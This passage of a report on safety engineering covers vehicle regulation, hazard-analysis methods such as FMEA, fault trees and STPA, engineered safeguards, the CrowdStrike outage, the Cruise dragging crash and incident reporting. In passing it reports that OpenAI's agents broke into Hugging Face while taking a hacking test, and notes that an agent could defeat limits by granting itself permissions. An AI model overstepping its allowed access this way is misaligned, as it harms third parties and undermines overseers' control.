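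The forum adopted the requirements in two forms. One is Regulation 185, which comes under a 1958 agreement and will bind the countries that apply it. In those countries, authorities approve vehicles before sale and accept each other's approvals. The regulation was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026). The secretary of the working party responsible for the rules expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

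The other form, Global Technical Regulation 26, comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to adopt it into law. The United States voted for it, but that vote alone does not require American manufacturers to write a safety case.

### Tesla's Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The government does not approve designs before sale, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a driverless taxi without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and says the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards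 as inapplicable.

A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that one concerns a standard that requires the driver to operate the brakes with a "foot control". NHTSA also asked about mirrors, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls for the certification. In *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, Lambert (2026) expects Tesla to argue that rules for human drivers do not apply to a car that has no human driver.

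This argument has some merit, because a brake pedal is useless in a car with no human driver. But Tesla could have asked for an exemption, as Amazon's Zoox did for its driverless taxi, although an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that Tesla's plans depend on making millions. Popa's *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the government proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving. This suggests that the requirement currently applies to such vehicles, although regulators sometimes change a rule just to remove doubt. NHTSA insists that the existing standards remain in force until it has finished revising them.

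Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October and marked the whole file confidential. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that only a 30-page guide for emergency services was public, and that NHTSA had not found that the car breached any standard. An audit query is not an accusation, and the agency closed a similar inquiry into Zoox in 2025, as Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* points out.

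NHTSA's decision will show little about how well the Cybercab drives. The disputed standards concern pedals, mirrors and indicators, and no federal standard tests whether an automated driving system detects pedestrians. The Cybercab could drive very well while breaking the brake pedal rule, and complying with every rule would not show that it drives well. The UN forum addressed part of this problem by amending about 90 older regulations, alongside its new one, so that they also fit vehicles without driver controls.

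### The EU AI Act's missing standards

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, if a high-risk AI system meets a *harmonised standard*, authorities presume that it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. They can still challenge this presumption with evidence. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request.

The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadlines, and in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A delay is probably better than making companies conform to standards that do not exist, but in the meantime neither the duties nor the presumption of conformity applies. The first draft standard to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management, which is again mainly about process. The Act also leaves detailed rules for cars and aircraft to the laws on those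 products, so the Act alone will not determine how driverless taxis are certified.

### Benchmark scores

AI developers often support safety claims with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Kroll and colleagues argue that these scores describe only one component of a system. A good score for fairness, robustness or alignment may be necessary, but it cannot establish that the system is safe, because safety also depends on the people, organisations and other software around the model.

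One example is a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment to estimate how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. A benchmark that measured how well the model predicted costs would have given it a higher score for predicting these lower costs.

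If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test questions, its failure rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If people ask it a million such questions a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 harmful answers. Real users may also ask different kinds of questions, and some will look for ones that produce harmful answers.

A bad benchmark score is often strong evidence of danger, because one weak component can be enough to cause harm, and developers can use a test of hacking skill to judge how secure a sandbox needs to be. Kroll and colleagues therefore go too far if they mean that benchmarks are nearly useless for safety. But OpenAI's agents were taking such a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and nobody could have predicted from a score on it whether the staff would stop the run after the alert of 27 June.

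## Methods for finding hazards before an accident

Standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require developers to look for hazards before anyone uses the system. Two common methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis, are more than 60 years old, and analysts use them mostly to look for things that could fail. With STPA, a newer method that Leveson based on her accident model STAMP, analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, whether or not anything has failed.

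An invented example can show how the three methods work. A driverless car has stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing. The car's software gives the command "proceed" when it calculates that the car may drive on. If it cannot determine whether the bus's signals are active, it sends pictures and a question to a remote assistant. The car also has a feature, like the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses in 2025, that moves it out of the way of buses and fire engines. Because we already know about this danger, the example is not a fair test of the methods.

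### FMEA: from the part to the consequence

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system could fail, called *failure modes*. For each failure mode, they work out the effect on the whole system, then look for causes and remedies. Many teams also score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

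| Part and failure mode | Effect | Severity × frequency × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: dirt covers the lens | The software misses the flashing lights, and the car drives on | 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 |
| Assistant's screen: the picture freezes | The assistant judges the bus by an old picture | 9 × 2 × 6 = 108 |
| Data link: the connection drops | The car waits for an answer and blocks the road | 3 × 7 × 1 = 21 |
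| Brakes: they release by themselves | The car rolls past the bus | 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 |

Working through a parts list makes it hard to forget a part, and a designer could otherwise easily overlook the danger of the frozen picture. Multiplying the scores is less useful, because a high score for frequency can make up for a low one for severity. As a result, a dropped connection ranks slightly above brakes that release near children.

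An FMEA usually covers one failure at a time, so analysts may miss two failures that are harmless separately but dangerous together. They would probably also miss the feature that makes way for buses, because the table lists only failures and here the feature does what its designers intended.

### Fault trees: from the accident back to its causes

Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories apparently developed in about 1962, works backward from one unwanted event. Analysts ask what could directly cause the event, then what could cause each of those causes. They join the causes with *gates*. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the causes below it happen, while one above an OR gate needs only one of them.

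In the school bus example, the unwanted event is the car driving past while the signals are active. The tree has an OR gate at the top and three branches. The probabilities are invented and apply to one encounter with a stopped bus.

| Branch | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The software errs alone | It misses the signals (1 in 1,000) AND then does not ask for help (1 in 10) | 1 in 10,000 |
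| The assistant errs | The car asks for help (1 in 50) AND the assistant wrongly answers that the signals are off (1 in 100) | 1 in 5,000 |
| The brakes fail | They release by themselves | 1 in 10 million |

At an AND gate, analysts multiply the probabilities, using for each event its probability given the events before it. At an OR gate they can add them, as long as the numbers are small. The total is

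(0.001 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.01) + 0.0000001 ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,300. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would illegally pass one about every three weeks.

The calculation also helps engineers compare remedies. Better brakes would barely reduce the total. If a second assistant had to confirm every answer that the signals were off, and the two made mistakes independently, the total would fall to about 1 in 9,800. But both assistants would see the same pictures, and if a tenth of the wrong answers came from pictures that misled everyone, the total would be about 1 in 8,200. A third assistant would then hardly help, because most of the remaining risk would come from the software's own misses.

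A fault tree's main weakness is that its total includes only the branches somebody thought of. This tree has no branch for the feature that makes way for buses. An analyst could add one, but would struggle to give it a probability, because the software makes this mistake every time certain conditions occur. AECL's analysts avoided the problem by leaving software errors out of the Therac-25's fault tree.

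### STPA: from losses to unsafe commands

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps.

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. In the example, the losses are an injured child and a blocked road. The hazards are that the car moves near the bus while children may be crossing (H-1), and that it stays in the way longer than it needs to (H-2).
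2. They draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what commands whom. Commands point down and feedback points up. The company is at the top, because it writes the software and trains the assistants. The software is below it, and the motor and brakes are at the bottom.
3. They take each command in the diagram and look for situations in which it would create a hazard.
4. They work out how each of these unsafe commands could come about, and how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the equipment.

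Where the assistant belongs in the diagram is debatable. It only gives information, but if the software always acts on that information, the assistant is in effect giving orders. Leveson and Thomas say that such choices seldom affect the results much, because a wrong answer that analysts do not examine as a command will come up when they examine feedback.

In the third step, analysts go through four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table does this for "proceed".

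| Type | When "proceed" would be unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | The software gives it while the bus's lights are flashing | H-1 |
| Not given | The software does not give it after the bus has switched off its lights and the road is clear | H-2 |
| Too early or too late | The software gives it when the lights go off, but before the last child has left the road | H-1 |
| | The software gives it long after the road is clear | H-2 |
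| Stopped too soon | The software ends it when the car is halfway past the bus, so the car blocks the children's way and hides them from other drivers | H-1, H-2 |

Standing still can be hazardous, and an analyst who overlooks this could easily leave out the second row. In September 2022 a robotaxi stopped on streetcar tracks in San Francisco and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) describe the case in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* and point out that a similar stop could have worse consequences elsewhere.

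Each entry has to describe the real situation, not the software's information about it. For example, "the lights are flashing" belongs in the table, but "the software has recorded the lights as off" belongs in the fourth step because it is a possible cause. Analysts list an unsafe command even if the design already has a safeguard against it, since the safeguard might not work.

For the first row, the fourth step might produce these *loss scenarios*:

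- The software registers the flashing lights, but the feature that makes way for buses overrides the rule to stay stopped.
- A lorry hides the lights, so the software records the bus as parked.
- The assistant answers that the signals are off because the picture has frozen, or because other cars are driving past the bus.
- The software correctly holds the car, but the brakes release.

The analysts then turn each scenario into a requirement. For the first scenario, they might write that no other function may move the car while it detects active signals.

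### What analysts would find with each method

The table is a judgement about typical use, since a good analyst can find almost anything with any method.

| Danger | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt covers the camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two failures happen together | Often missed | Yes | Yes |
| The car makes way for the bus at the wrong time | Probably missed | Only if someone suggests it | Likely, because analysts ask why the car might move |
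| A burning battery damages the brake lines | Partly | Only if someone suggests it | Easily missed |
| How often the car will pass a bus | Rough scores | A number, if the data are good | No |

The fourth row reflects a limit that Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. A control structure shows who commands what, but usually not which parts are close together or how a fire could spread.

Another of the older methods, the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), deals with messages between components. Analysts combine guide words such as "late", "no" and "other than" with everything that a system sends or measures. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA* (Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat) applies the method to a quarry with driverless trucks. The guide words "other than" led the analysts to a case where a truck receives the wrong route and enters an area where people are working.

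For the school bus, the HAZOP guide word "late" suggests a danger that the scenarios above omit. The assistant correctly answers that the signals are off, but the bus driver switches them on before the answer reaches the car. HAZOP would be less helpful with the feature that makes way for buses, because guide words describe departures from the intended design, and the problem with that feature is the design itself.

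### CAST: analysing an accident afterwards

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. According to the training slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024), analysts use STPA to find inadequate control in a design and CAST to find the inadequate control that led to an accident.

Investigators first establish what happened, without assigning blame, and draw the control structure as it was at the time. For each person, organisation and program in it, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its action seemed right or followed from its design. They then look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes in how people worked, and finally recommend changes.

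Suppose that the car in the example passes the bus after a wrong answer from the assistant. An investigator looking for a root cause might ask why the car moved, find the wrong answer, and recommend more training. With CAST, the investigator would still examine the assistant's mistake, but would also ask:

- What did the pictures show, and how long did the assistant have to look at them?
- Could the assistant answer "I can't tell"?
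- Why was one answer enough to move the car?
- How did managers find out about wrong answers, and what had they done about earlier ones?

*System safety engineering*, a summary of Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, describes CAST as a shift from looking for "the cause" to looking for the reasons people acted as they did. CAST is likely to produce a longer list of recommendations, but it gives the company little help in deciding which to carry out first.

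### Do analysts find more with STPA?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods did and many more, and took much less time and money. But they developed and teach STPA, and their handbook does not describe the individual studies.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, compared FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and one other method on digital control systems for nuclear plants. According to Leveson, the system under study had had a real incident that the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. This is a good design because the analysts could not use hindsight, but it involved only one incident, and the result may have depended on who was in each team.

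EPRI itself was more cautious, concluding that no single method, in its current form, could deal with all the hazards of digital control systems. It suggested combining two methods. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, then developed a procedure that uses both STPA and fault trees.

Kim describes two other cases in slides about subsea equipment. Two people spent three months applying STPA to the American missile defence system, which had already been through standard hazard analyses. They found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. The Japanese space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree analysis, plus additional hazards.

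The missile defence case is good evidence that STPA can be useful, but weaker evidence that it is better than other methods. A second team might have found new flaws with any method, simply by looking again. A fair comparison would need separate teams of similar skill, with the same information and time.

In a 2015 experiment, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply FMEA, fault trees and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision avoidance system. The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The experiment measured what beginners wrote down, so it cannot show whether experienced engineers would make a system safer by using STPA.

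In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision avoidance system and concluded that the two gave similar results. Although they studied only one system, their finding casts doubt on the claim that STPA always reveals many more scenarios. The evidence as a whole suggests that adding STPA to an older analysis is worthwhile for software-heavy systems, but it does not justify dropping the older analysis.

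### Eight methods applied to the Uber crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods, including a fault tree and CAST, to the Uber crash in Tempe. They wanted to choose a method for a possible British agency that would investigate road crashes.

The fault tree for the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg has only AND gates, because it describes a crash that had already happened. It has three main branches: Herzberg crossed where she did, automatic braking was off, and the operator reacted too late. The CAST analysis also includes the lack of federal and state rules for testing, and Volvo's permission for Uber to disable the car's braking system.

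The researchers preferred a third method, AcciMap. It arranges decisions and events in levels, from the equipment up to governments and international bodies, and connects them with arrows. Their AcciMap had 39 decisions, actions and events, and they derived 21 possible recommendations from it. They rated each method on how many levels of a system it covered, how well it fitted a theory of accidents, how sound it was as a method and how practical it was. AcciMap came first or tied for first on every criterion.

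This comparison is weak evidence that AcciMap is better than CAST. It tested the methods against a theory of accidents from Jens Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and the researchers admit that AcciMap's good result on that test is perhaps unsurprising. They also based the practical ratings on their own expertise and experience with the methods.

The study's reliance on news reports and the NTSB's short preliminary report affected its results more than the choice of diagram did. The researchers described the road as unlit and recommended better lighting, but the NTSB later found that street lights lit the road. None of the eight analyses includes the fact that the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Investigators found this in the car's data, and no method of arranging already known facts could have revealed it.

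### Objections to STPA

The work can grow quickly. A modest system with 10 commands, 4 types of unsafe command and 5 relevant situations for each has 200 combinations to consider. If each combination has 5 possible causes, the team has 1,000 scenarios to write and check. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few broad commands and adding detail only where it matters. This helps, but the team must then judge what matters before finishing the analysis.

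Results also depend on the analyst. Someone who has never watched children leave a school bus may not think of the child still in the road after the lights go off. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps. But a formal structure can only guide where the analyst looks. Other methods have the same problem. For most of their eight methods, Stanton and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether different analysts would reach the same results.

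STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people do not behave randomly in the required sense. They are right about design errors like the one in Ariane 5, but they go too far about people. A company whose assistants answer thousands of questions can count the wrong answers and use the error rate as a probability, as long as the assistants' working conditions do not change. Managers with money for 10 repairs also have to choose among 1,000 scenarios, and ranking them by the seriousness of the loss will not help much if most of them end with an injured child. Combining STPA with fault trees, as Sandia did, seems better than avoiding numbers altogether.

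Analysts cannot prove that they have found everything. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command "provably complete", which may be true, since a command is either given or not, and then only its timing and duration can be wrong. But the possible situations and causes have no natural end, so a list of them cannot be proven complete. Their handbook, for example, puts "Etc." at the end of a list of reasons why an aircraft's braking computer might not register a landing.

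The same is true of a fault tree, where the gap can be harder to notice because the analysis ends in a precise number.

### Teams of people and automated systems

Thieme and colleagues, summarising three workshops of safety experts, report that many existing methods are inadequate for autonomous systems because they do not cover hardware, software and people together.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for analysing risks at the points where people and AI exchange information. Analysts draw the person's and the machine's decisions as two connected loops and mark each exchange between them. They then ask standard questions about each exchange: whether the output is accurate, whether it stays the same if the input changes slightly, whether the system reports how certain it is, and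 whether the person uses the output as the designer intended.

The researchers imagine an AI program that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. The program might keep changing its recommendation, or the controller might be unable to understand it in time. The researchers then trace what these failures might lead to. After several bad experiences, a controller might ignore the program even when it is right, or accept its advice without understanding it. A list of failed parts would probably leave out both reactions.

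The questions would also help analysts examine the remote assistant's role, for example by leading them to ask whether the software treats a hesitant answer like a confident one. But the researchers, who work for the British engineering company Synoptix, say their method is not exhaustive and should supplement older ones. They illustrate it with one invented system and do not test whether analysts find more hazards with it.

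### Language models as analysts

A language model can quickly suggest situations and causes, which could reduce the work that STPA requires. In a study first released in 2023, Yi Qi and colleagues tested this by using ChatGPT to help analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT was not reliable enough to do the analysis alone, but that it might do better than human experts if the work was carefully divided between it and people. Models in 2026 are far more capable, so the finding about reliability may be out of date. The study also cannot show how often current models list hazards that don't exist or miss real ones.

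Checking the suggestions could take up much of the time saved. If an engineer needs five minutes per scenario, checking 1,000 scenarios takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks. False suggestions waste some of this time, but omissions are more dangerous because a long, fluent list can make an analysis look finished.

It is safer for engineers to write their own list of hazards before comparing it with a model's, so that the model can add to their ideas without limiting what they think of. Asking the model to check its own list would be a poor safeguard, because it might overlook the same danger twice.

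## Safeguards, incident reporting and independent investigation

No hazard analysis finds every hazard, so engineers also build *independent safeguards*, protections that still work when the system they guard against has failed. Every safeguard works only under certain conditions, but a good one can stop an accident whose cause nobody foresaw. For example, a circuit that cut the Therac-25's beam after one excessive pulse would have limited the harm from both of its known software errors, even before anyone had found them.

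### Interlocks, simple controllers and limits

A microwave oven has a hardware interlock, a set of switches that cut the power when someone opens the door, whatever the timer is doing. The interlock has to sense the door directly, because if it relied on the oven's software to detect whether the door was shut, a software error could make the interlock fail too.

An interlock has to work after months of disuse, during which it may have broken without anyone noticing. If an interlock breaks at an average rate of λ per year and technicians test it every *T* years, the chance that it is broken when needed is about λ*T*/2. An interlock that breaks on average once in 50 years and is tested yearly fails about 1% of the times it is needed. With monthly tests, this falls to about 0.08%.

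Some dangers are too complicated for a switch to detect. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a design for such cases that uses two controllers. A complex one normally runs the equipment, and a much simpler one, which engineers can check thoroughly, takes over when the equipment gets too close to danger. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls were based on those of the older 747.

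The simple controller has to take over while it can still prevent the accident. Suppose that it can only brake a car, at 6 m/s², and needs half a second to take over. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the car stops in

0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres.

At 20 m/s (45 mph) the car needs 43 metres to stop, so the simple controller must start braking when an obstacle is that far away. If fog prevents the sensors from detecting anything beyond 25 metres, the car must not go faster than about 33 mph. The design also fails if both controllers depend on the same false sensor reading, or if braking is the wrong response.

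Engineers can also limit what the automation may command, so that a person or another device can undo a mistake. The limit has to apply to the total effect. Boeing originally limited each activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX, but not the sum of several activations. A limit can be too strict, as when Uber's cap on automatic braking left its test car unable to stop in time. For an AI agent, a comparable limit might be an account that can read files but not change them, which works only if the agent cannot give itself more permissions.

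Many companies rely on a human backup, as Uber did in Tempe, but this works only if the person is alert and has enough time and information to step in.

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike update

A software update can put the same fault into millions of machines at once. In a *staged release*, a company installs a new version on a few machines, waits, and continues only if they work properly.

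On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon program, which monitors Windows computers for attacks. More than 8 million computers crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand because the machines crashed before they could download a fix.

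CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake the company made in February. Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns that the company sends out. A new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the 21st field in every pattern accepted anything, so the program never tried to read a 21st value. But one of the July patterns required a particular value in that field. When the program tried to read it, it reached memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

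CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern, but its 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field. A separate program then checked the July update and approved it, because that program was also designed for 21 values. This was a common-cause failure, like the one in the acceptance test for Mars Climate Orbiter. Falcon had also passed Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests used the pattern files that existed at the time. CrowdStrike classed later files as "configuration data", not code, and did not release them in stages.

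A trial on a few hundred ordinary computers would almost certainly have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike now sends each update to a test group and then to successively larger groups, pausing after each, and can reverse the update if problems appear. It also lets customers decide when to install the files, and has added checks on the number of fields. The company had released updates quickly because delays leave customers exposed to new attacks, but an hour's trial would have done little harm compared with this outage.

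Staged release works best when a fault is frequent and easy to notice. CrowdStrike's fault would have shown up on almost every computer in a trial, but Waymo's school bus fault led to only about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A trial with 100 of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars would have covered about 65,000 miles a week, so the first citation would have taken about 18 weeks on average. The trial would have kept the fault out of the other cars while it ran, but Waymo would probably have ended it long before 18 weeks had passed.

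Different versions of the software must also work safely when they run at the same time. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth responded to the same orders with old code, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

A company should decide in advance what results will make it stop a release, because people who have promised one tend to find reasons to dismiss bad results. Suppose a trial group of 10,000 computers normally averages one crash, and the company will stop if it sees five or more. If crashes are independent, a harmless update will trigger the rule about 0.4% of the time, while an update that causes ten times as many crashes will trigger it about 97% of the time. In 2024 NHTSA required the driverless taxi company Cruise to report the benchmarks it would use to decide when to expand its service,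 and any that would make it cut back.

### The Cruise crash

A safeguard can itself injure someone. Cars run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, could pull out of traffic by themselves after a collision. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco did this while a woman was trapped underneath it, injuring her.

Koopman (2024) reconstructs the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using two reports that Cruise commissioned. The woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's because of oncoming traffic. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car had tracked both her and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

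The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car would have avoided her if it had braked immediately, but its software didn't send the braking command until about half a second after she entered the lane, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

The Cruise car's front wheel ran over the pedestrian, and the car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, because the software had classified the crash as a side impact. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, although her legs were visible in one of its cameras. It stopped when the resistance of her body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The engineering consultants Cruise hired identified no hardware or software failure.

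Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise was also under pressure over cars that had blocked streets and emergency crews. But a manoeuvre that is safe after a minor collision can be disastrous after a car has run somebody over. The software had to distinguish between these cases just after the impact, when the woman was too close to the car for its lidar to detect her properly. The industry calls the intended result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term does not guarantee the lowest possible risk.

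He recommends that a car wait briefly for a remote assistant before it moves after a collision. In San Francisco an assistant connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car followed his recommendation more closely after it hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote assistant called the emergency services before directing it to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. Waiting for an assistant blocks traffic for only a few seconds or minutes, but Waymo's wrong answer from Michigan shows that an assistant can also misjudge a scene.

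### What Cruise told regulators

In January 2024, Cruise released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024). It found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's managers planned to show the full video and let the "video speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full.

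Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But it left the dragging out of the written report it had to file within a day, even though the form included a request for post-crash details. It also left the dragging out of its 11 October update. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

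Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. In November 2024 it admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

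Quinn Emanuel had concluded ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had tried to mislead regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and severely criticised Cruise's leaders, so it did not simply excuse the company. But it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. A company might admit to a charge to avoid a trial, so Cruise's admission does not prove that the lawyers were wrong, but it does show why an investigation commissioned by a company cannot replace an independent one.

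The case also shows why investigators need the raw data. On the night of the crash, Cruise's staff worked from a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. It supported their view that a human driver had caused the crash, which was true but incomplete. The 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the staff were not notified until 6:28, when the car had uploaded the rest of its data. The full video shows only what happened in front of the cameras, so investigators also needed the car's sensor data, classifications and commands to find out why it moved. Someone also has to review the data. NHTSA had the full video a month before a written report described the dragging.

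### The American crash-reporting order

Cruise had filed its reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or a partial one like Ford's BlueCruise, was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed some of the rules. The table draws on summaries from the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) and the trade magazine FleetOwner (*NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

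| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crash | Report within one day, update on the tenth | Report within five days |
| Crash involving several companies' products | Every company reports | One report is usually enough |
| Month without a crash | Report required | No report |

A crash counts as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag inflates. For automated driving systems, it also counts if a vehicle has to be towed away. The amended order runs until April 2028, and the maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day.

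The longer deadline is probably not the most important change. Cruise's first report was on time but incomplete, and four more days may help an honest company get the facts right. But evidence could disappear in the meantime. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash the day it happened. It filed its required report on 28 January, and the agency opened an investigation that day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

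A more serious limit is that companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential. Cruise omitted the dragging from this part of its reports. If NHTSA grants such a request, outsiders can see that a car hit a pedestrian but not what the car did next. The order also doesn't cover events without a crash, such as Waymo's school bus violations.

### Independent investigators

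The NTSB investigates accidents in aviation and other transport. It can demand evidence but can only recommend changes, whereas NHTSA can order recalls and impose penalties. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly because a regulator's own decisions may contribute to an accident, as the FAA's later did in the 737 MAX crashes. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict partial automation to the conditions it was designed for. Five replied, but Tesla had not answered by February 2020.

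This weakness has an advantage, because people may speak more openly to investigators who cannot punish them. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB lets companies take part in its investigations as "parties", as Waymo is doing in Santa Monica. The companies' engineers understand the equipment best, but the companies have an interest in the result. The board therefore keeps control of the analysis and can remove a party that breaks the rules, as it did with Tesla in 2018. By contrast, OpenAI chose which week the outside reviewers of its 2026 break-in would examine.

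### Protected reports in aviation

Investigations usually begin after somebody has been hurt. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

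The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA's role is important because it has no power over a pilot's licence. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

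The system has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, they cannot show how often a problem occurs, but a single good report can reveal a confusing instruction.

### Reporting duties for AI incidents

AI developers have only recently had to report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to do so since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The EU has postponed a similar duty for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027.

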